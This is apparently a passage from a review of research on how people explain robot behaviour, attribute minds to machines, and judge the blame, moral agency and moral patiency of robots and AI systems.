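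Gyevnar and colleagues found phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "in order to" or "to let", even in 38 percent of the plain descriptions. But the most common phrase on their list was "wait to", which is weak evidence that the writer had a goal in mind.

Half of the 54 writers read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only about a "car". This made no detectable difference to how purposeful or how good raters found their explanations. The researchers conclude that people have no qualms about attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to autonomous vehicles, but the finding only concerns what people write. The questions in the second study referred to a self-driving car whichever version the writer had seen, so the finding doesn't show whether readers consider talk of goals equally fitting for a car with a human driver.

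A robot's appearance seems to have only a small effect on the explanations people expect from it. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in Britain one of three home robots: a Toyota machine with a single arm, the small humanoid Nao, or Nadine, which looks very much like a woman. Participants read descriptions of ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each. The researchers classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied thinking, wanting, perceiving, feeling or choosing. The share of anthropomorphic explanations was 64 percent for the Toyota robot, 72 percent for Nao and 74 percent for Nadine.

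The correlation with human-likeness (0.18) was statistically significant, but the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number, and no individual kind of anthropomorphic explanation rose significantly with human-likeness. A clearer difference was that people used machine language, such as "scanned" or "sensor", more often for the Toyota robot than for the other two.

Of the 1,800 explanations, only four mentioned a feeling and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives. The lack of feelings fits the low ratings robots get on Affect in the A-M-R model, though the tasks probably contributed. Few people would mention feelings to explain why a human housekeeper watered a plant, and the study had no human for comparison.

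The high share of anthropomorphic explanations depends on how Kopecka and Such classified them. They put "To keep the plant healthy" under desire, following Malle's category of unmarked desires. But people could say the same of an automatic sprinkler and mean the purpose for which someone installed it. They also counted "The fridge was empty" as perception, but not an explanation that mentioned triggered sensors. Someone who says a person went shopping "because the fridge was empty" clearly implies that the shopper knew it. With a robot, the speaker may mean that it knew, or only that an empty fridge sets it off, as a cold room sets off a thermostat. In Malle's scheme, the first meaning is a reason and the second is a cause, and a coder can't tell from the sentence alone which one applies.

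Programming raises a similar problem. Kopecka and Such counted "Because it's been programmed to separate lights and darks" as not anthropomorphic. In Malle's theory, it could be a causal history explanation, which applies only to intentional actions. A person can say that strict parents made someone careful with money and still think he saves on purpose. Likewise, an owner might say that a robot separates the laundry because of its programming, and also that it wants to keep the whites white. But *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* notes that causal histories can make an agent look less rational and less in control than reasons do.

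### Robots that give reasons

If people explain what robots do by reasons, engineers might make robots easier to understand by having them state their reasons, as de Graaf and Malle recommended in 2017. Thellman and de Graaf add that such a robot would have to tell its intentional actions from its accidents, so that it gives reasons for the actions and only causes for the accidents. It would also have to choose what to include, because people don't want to hear every goal and subgoal that led to an action, and often they want to know why the robot did not do something else.

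Giving a reason also invites scrutiny. Malle describes how Ben might respond when Anne says that she went to the kitchen to get water for his plants. He could object that the plants aren't dry, or ask since when she cares about them or why she is doing this at four in the morning. People could challenge a robot in the same ways, and the question about caring would be awkward. A robot that says it wanted to help the plants has used the language of caring, and some listeners may come to expect more care from it than it can provide.

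People sometimes overestimate what a robot can do. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 people a video in which a man tried to trick the robot Pepper by moving a ball from under one cup to another while Pepper was looking away. Nineteen percent attributed Pepper's behaviour to a belief that the man was deceiving it. According to the researchers, robots generally have no working equivalent of such a belief, which is about another person's intentions. An engineer who wants a robot to explain itself would need to correct such assumptions, but explanations in terms of beliefs may encourage them.

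A justification gives a reason and presents it as a good one. In *The power of justifications to repair human-robot trust, even under moral disagreement* (2025), Elizabeth Phillips and Malle report that a robot's justification can restore lost trust even among people who disagree with its moral decision. People can have this kind of trust without thinking that the robot really weighed the reasons it gives.

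### Whether people mean it literally

The main objection to treating these explanations as evidence that people think robots have minds is that people can talk about a robot's beliefs without thinking it has any, just as they can with a car. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke make this point about their own study, and Gyevnar and colleagues allow that people may only find it convenient to reason as if machines had mental states.

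Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance. A person can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as a rational player that wants to win and asking what its best move would be. This is easier than studying its circuits or its program, which would be possible in principle but far too complicated. The prediction works equally well whether or not the person thinks the computer wants anything.

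An owner who says that the robot "thought the food was ready" could therefore have several things in mind:

- that the robot literally had this thought (realism);
- that its software had classified the food as ready, for which "thought" is a handy abbreviation (reductionism);
- that it had the thought within a kind of make-believe, much as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street (fictionalism);
- nothing definite about its mind, the word being merely useful for predicting what the robot will do (instrumentalism).

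All four owners would say the same sentence, and a coder would code all four as marked beliefs. Whether all four have attributed a belief to the robot depends on what "attribute" means. If it means thinking that the robot really has the belief, only the first owner has done so, and studies of explanation overstate how much mind people attribute to robots. If treating the robot as though it had the belief is enough, the others may count too, but then the studies don't show which mental states people think the robot really has.

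The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer defend a version of the third position. They argue that people take social robots as depictions of social agents, somewhat as an audience takes an actor as Hamlet. Malle and Xuan Zhao responded in a commentary, *The now and future of social robots as depictions* (2023). The depiction view explains why people can chat with a robot and then switch it off without unease. It fits less easily with self-driving cars, because people describe them in terms of goals even though nobody built them to portray characters.

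Kopecka and Such propose instead that people attribute minds to robots at two levels. People may spontaneously perceive even a one-armed machine as having mental capacities, yet deny that it has any when asked directly. This would explain why a high share of explanations are anthropomorphic even though ratings in many surveys are low. But owners who use mental words only for convenience would produce the same pattern, and Kopecka and Such did not ask their participants whether they believed what they wrote.

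Some evidence suggests that the attributions are more than a manner of speaking. In the study with Pepper, participants who thought the robot knew about the deception were less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a later negotiation task. But the researchers did not assign people to hold this view, so those who held it may have differed in other ways. People can also act on a make-believe while it lasts, as they do when they haggle in a board game.

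Malle wrote in 1997 that a theory of everyday explanation succeeds if it describes and predicts the explanations people give, whether or not those explanations are true. This was a safe position for human behaviour, because people who explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires nearly always think that others have them. But people may explain a robot's actions this way without thinking it has beliefs or desires, so researchers would have to ask them both why the robot did something and whether they meant the answer literally.

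## How attributed minds affect judgments of agency, responsibility and moral patiency

People usually want to know why someone did something before they decide how much to blame them. *A theory of blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) incorporates this idea and describes blame as the result of a series of separate judgments.

Suppose a home robot gives an old man twice his usual dose of heart medicine. To blame the robot, an observer first has to see this as a norm violation and think the robot caused it. The observer then considers whether the robot did it on purpose. If so, blame depends on the robot's reasons. It deserves little blame if it doubled the dose because a doctor had phoned to change the prescription, but a lot if it wanted to keep the man asleep. If the observer thinks the overdose was unintentional, blame depends, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* summarises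 the model, on whether the robot was obliged to prevent the harm and able to do so. A robot in charge of the man's medicines would therefore be blamed more than a vacuum cleaner that knocked a second pill into his cup.

Only some of these steps require the observer to attribute a mind to the robot:

| Step | Question about the robot | What the observer must attribute to it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm violation | Did something happen that should not have? | Nothing mental |
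| Causation | Did the robot cause it? | Nothing mental |
| Intentionality | Did it act on purpose? | Desire, belief, intention, awareness and skill |
| Reasons, if intentional | Why did it do this? | Particular beliefs and desires |
| Obligation, if unintentional | Was it the robot's duty to prevent this? | A role, and probably some grasp of norms |
| Capacity, if unintentional | Could it have prevented this? | Foreseeing the harm and being able to act differently |

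Most of these capacities resemble items in Moral and Mental Regulation or Reality Interaction, two of Malle's three dimensions. No step requires people to judge whether the robot can feel pain or joy, so if the model is right, people can blame a robot that they think feels nothing.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found support for the early steps. People blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that conformed to it, by about the same amount for humans and machines. When two agents were involved, blaming one more meant blaming the other less, whichever was the machine.

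*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with short stories about robots and humans. When the stories described a robot in mental terms, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones, but they did not consider the bad ones more intentional. This is consistent with the path model, in which people also blame agents for harm they should have prevented. But the result would be the same if people were simply reacting to the bad outcome.

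### Choice, intention and the soul

In *Bringing free will down to earth*, Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014) examined which attributed capacities are associated with blame. They gave each of 197 people recruited online a description of one of five agents: a normal human, an "akratic" human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions, a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body, an AI in a human body, or an advanced robot. Participants rated how much blame the agent deserved for each of seven transgressions, then answered questions about the agent's capacities, including whether it could choose and form intentions, and whether it had a soul.

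According to Brown University, the best predictors of blame were the ability to choose intentionally and freedom from the control of others, while having a soul predicted it poorly. Participants generally thought that the akratic human had a soul and the cyborg did not, yet they blamed the cyborg more. Ladak and colleagues report that participants blamed the normal human most, followed by the cyborg, the AI in a human body, the akratic human and the robot.

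Even the robot received blame near the middle of the scale, which is a lot for an agent that supposedly cannot choose. Some participants may have thought that an advanced robot can choose, or may have blamed it just for causing the harm. Because participants rated blame before choice, they may also have attributed choice to an agent to justify having blamed it.

A second experiment, with 124 new participants, used four agents to cover every combination of soul and choice: a normal human with both, an akratic human with only a soul, a cyborg with only choice, and a robot with neither. Choice and intention again predicted blame best. Having a soul independently contributed 7 percent to judgments of free will and nothing to blame, although 68 percent of participants said they believed in souls.

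This is good evidence that people don't need to see a soul in an agent to blame it. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the only agent with choice and no soul had a human brain, and nobody in the second experiment judged a robot that could choose. The closest agent to such a robot in either experiment was the AI in a human body, which people blamed less than the cyborg.

### The robot that lets four people die

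Malle and his colleagues have also compared how much people blame a human and a robot for the same decision. In their story, four miners are trapped in a runaway train that will crash into a wall. A repairman, or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner working there.

In 2015 Malle and his colleagues studied a dilemma in which switching a train sacrifices one person to save others. People blamed a human more for switching the train than for doing nothing. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports the reverse for robots, with more blame for doing nothing. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes a milder difference in the early results, with robots blamed almost as much for doing nothing as for switching. In both accounts, switching the train did not increase blame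 for the robot as much as it did for the human. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reports that people in the United States and Japan judged robots similarly.

In the early studies, about 30 percent of participants rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. Most of the others gave the same kinds of reasons for their judgments of the human and the robot: how many people died, whether the action was permissible and whether the agent had a choice. This affects how to interpret average blame scores, since participants may give a low score because they think the robot chose well or because they think blaming a robot makes no sense.

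The 2016 paper tested whether the asymmetry depends on what the robot looks like. The story came with drawings, and the agent was a stationary AI, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a human. Across three studies, people showed the asymmetry for the mechanical robot but not for the humanoid one.

Attributed mind could explain this, because robots that look more human also tend to score higher on all three of Malle's dimensions. But Malle and Scheutz did not measure those dimensions. In the first study, they asked 633 people how much they would trust and rely on the agent, how intelligent it was and how well its co-workers liked it. The asymmetry also disappeared when the story emphasized the victims more, for example with the statement that the robot could "direct the train toward the single miner". That wording changes nothing about the robot's mind, so attributed mind cannot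 be the whole explanation.

Two other explanations fit the path model. People may apply different norms to robots, expecting them to save the larger number. The early results support this, since participants considered the sacrifice more permissible for a robot, and far fewer thought it wrong when a robot made it. Or people may apply the same norm but sympathise with a man who cannot bring himself to kill someone, and not with a machine they think has no feelings. On this second explanation, Affect would matter to blame after all, by softening it. Malle and his colleagues returned to the dilemma in *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025).

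The asymmetry probably doesn't extend to every decision. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reviews one study of self-driving cars that found less blame for the automated driver when a human driver had also made a mistake, and another that found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and Francis, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people, who approved less of an end-of-life decision when an AI doctor made it, partly because they thought the AI was less competent.

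### Perceived agency and the weight of harm

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) varied a machine's apparent mind directly in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*. They analysed answers from 625 people in Britain, who each read about "Alice", either a human or one of four machines. A few words in the description presented each machine as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. Participants judged how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's action was in nine scenarios, such as digging through an unmarked grave or swerving into a pedestrian to avoid a falling tree.

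The researchers wanted to know how much harm and intention each contribute to wrongness. They fitted this equation, in which W is wrongness, H is harm, I is intention, and all three run from 0 to 1:

W = constant + b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI

The last term lets harm count for more when the action seems intentional. They dropped the coefficients that did not hold up in both of their analyses and arrived at the weights below. The last column gives the predicted wrongness of a severe accident (H = 1, I = 0).

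| Alice is... | Constant | Harm | Intention | Harm × intention | Severe accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.372 | 0.226 | 0.37 |
| a machine with high agency | 0.198 | 0.215 | 0.222 | 0.310 | 0.41 |
| a machine with low agency | 0.198 | 0.380 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.58 |

People judged an accident much more harshly when a low-agency machine caused it than when a human did, but only slightly more harshly when a high-agency machine caused it. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average gap between judgments of the machine and the human was 0.068 for low agency and 0.030 for high agency. Seeing more agency in a machine can therefore make people more lenient about its accidents, even though blame requires agency.

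Zhang and colleagues also conclude that intention counts for more when a machine has more agency, but this conclusion depends on their dropping some coefficients. With all the coefficients from their main analysis, and harm at its median of 0.4, the weight of intention is 0.25 for both kinds of machine. In their other analysis, which compares each participant's answers only with one another, intention counts for less when agency is high. The finding about harm holds in both analyses.

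The researchers say that agency matters and experience does not, because no coefficient for experience held up in both analyses. They allow that particular feelings, such as guilt and remorse, might still matter. They measured agency by self-restraint, telling right from wrong and memory, which fall under two different dimensions in Malle's account.

Other evidence suggests that attributing feelings to machines does affect how people see them as moral agents. Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave different backstories to robots that had committed transgressions. People attributed more moral knowledge to the robots with emotional backstories than to the others. Perhaps people find it hard to imagine that a robot could understand that hurting someone is wrong without knowing what being hurt is like.

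Ladak and colleagues found a similar link across 14 AI systems. They measured moral agency by asking how wrong it would be for the system to harm a person, and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Among the AIs, a 10-point higher rating for mental agency went with a 2.8-point higher rating for moral agency, and a 10-point higher rating for experience went with a 2.6-point higher one. Among the animals, people and objects in the study, experience made no difference after controlling for mental agency. The size of the link between experience and moral agency for AIs is uncertain, because it falls from 2.6 points to about 1 in a model fitted to all 26 entities.

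The two kinds of mind explained only 11 percent of the variation in ratings of the AIs' moral agency. Participants rated Cicero, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy, highest of the 14 AIs on mental agency (39 out of 100), but only two others scored lower on moral agency. Tesla's Full Self-Driving car scored highest on moral agency, at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee. Participants may have been thinking more about the harm a system could do than about its mind, since a car can kill people, unlike a program that plays a board game.

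### Which machines people think can be wronged

Kurt Gray and Wegner later made their 2007 proposal more explicit, arguing that people treat a being as a moral patient mainly because they perceive it as having Experience. Monroe, Guglielmo and Malle (2012) took the opposing view on morality in general in *Morality goes beyond mind perception*. The path model supports that title's claim for blame, because it starts with a norm violation and a cause, neither of which is a fact about anyone's mind, but it has no counterpart for patiency. Brown University's list of Malle's publications has no title on moral patiency between 2011 and 2026, so the evidence about machines as patients comes from other researchers.

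Ladak and colleagues measured moral patiency by asking people how wrong it would be to harm each entity and how much moral concern it deserves. Among the AIs, 10 more points of experience went with 4.3 more points of patiency, while 10 more points of mental agency went with 2.0 more points of patiency. The robot puppy Jennie scored highest on both experience (17) and patiency (36), and the Roomba vacuum cleaner scored lowest on both (5 and 18). Experience therefore seems to matter more than agency here, as Gray and Wegner would expect.

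But people also grant moral concern to things in which they see almost no mind. Participants rated a river very low on both agency and experience, yet rated it higher on patiency than any of the AIs. A corporation also scored low on experience but moderately on patiency. People may care about a river because others drink from it and animals live in it, in which case harming it wrongs them rather than the river. Similarly, they may care about a robot puppy because it belongs to somebody. After an extra analysis, Ladak and colleagues consider it unlikely that concern for owners explains their results. The four AIs rated highest on patiency all had physical bodies, including the Tesla, which people don't generally buy for companionship.

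These are only correlations, and people who already care about a machine may be more likely to see feelings in it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) instead reports four experiments with 2,702 people in total. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant". In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a breeze cools the room and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as that robots and AIs deserve respect.

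The first experiment, with 254 people, varied only autonomy, which raised support for treating AIs well by about 0.6 of a point. The second, with 256 people, varied only sentience, which raised support by about 0.3 of a point, just short of statistical significance. Participants also inferred traits that the descriptions left out. Those who read that Corion was autonomous rated it about 30 points higher, out of 100, for sentience. Autonomy could therefore have raised support by making Corion seem able to feel, so the two results don't rule out the view that Experience alone makes something a moral patient.

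The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, largely ruled out this route by describing Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Participants who read that it was autonomous but had no feelings were still more supportive of better treatment for AIs than those who read that it had neither capacity. Sentience had the larger effect in the third experiment, but in the fourth the two effects were similar, each accounting for about 2 percent of the variation in support. Describing a sentient Corion as autonomous too made no clear further difference in either experiment.

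Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience affects reactions more than autonomy does, with average effects of 0.90 and 0.70 standard deviations across the four experiments. Those averages cover seven outcomes, including how much mind people saw in Corion, where sentience had a clearly larger effect, so they are weak evidence about moral concern in particular. The description of sentience also combined moods and pleasure with "unlimited sensing capacities", although the A-M-R model separates them. Finally, the moral questions concerned robots and AIs in general, and someone may well think it wrong to make Corion work overtime without changing their mind about any other machine.
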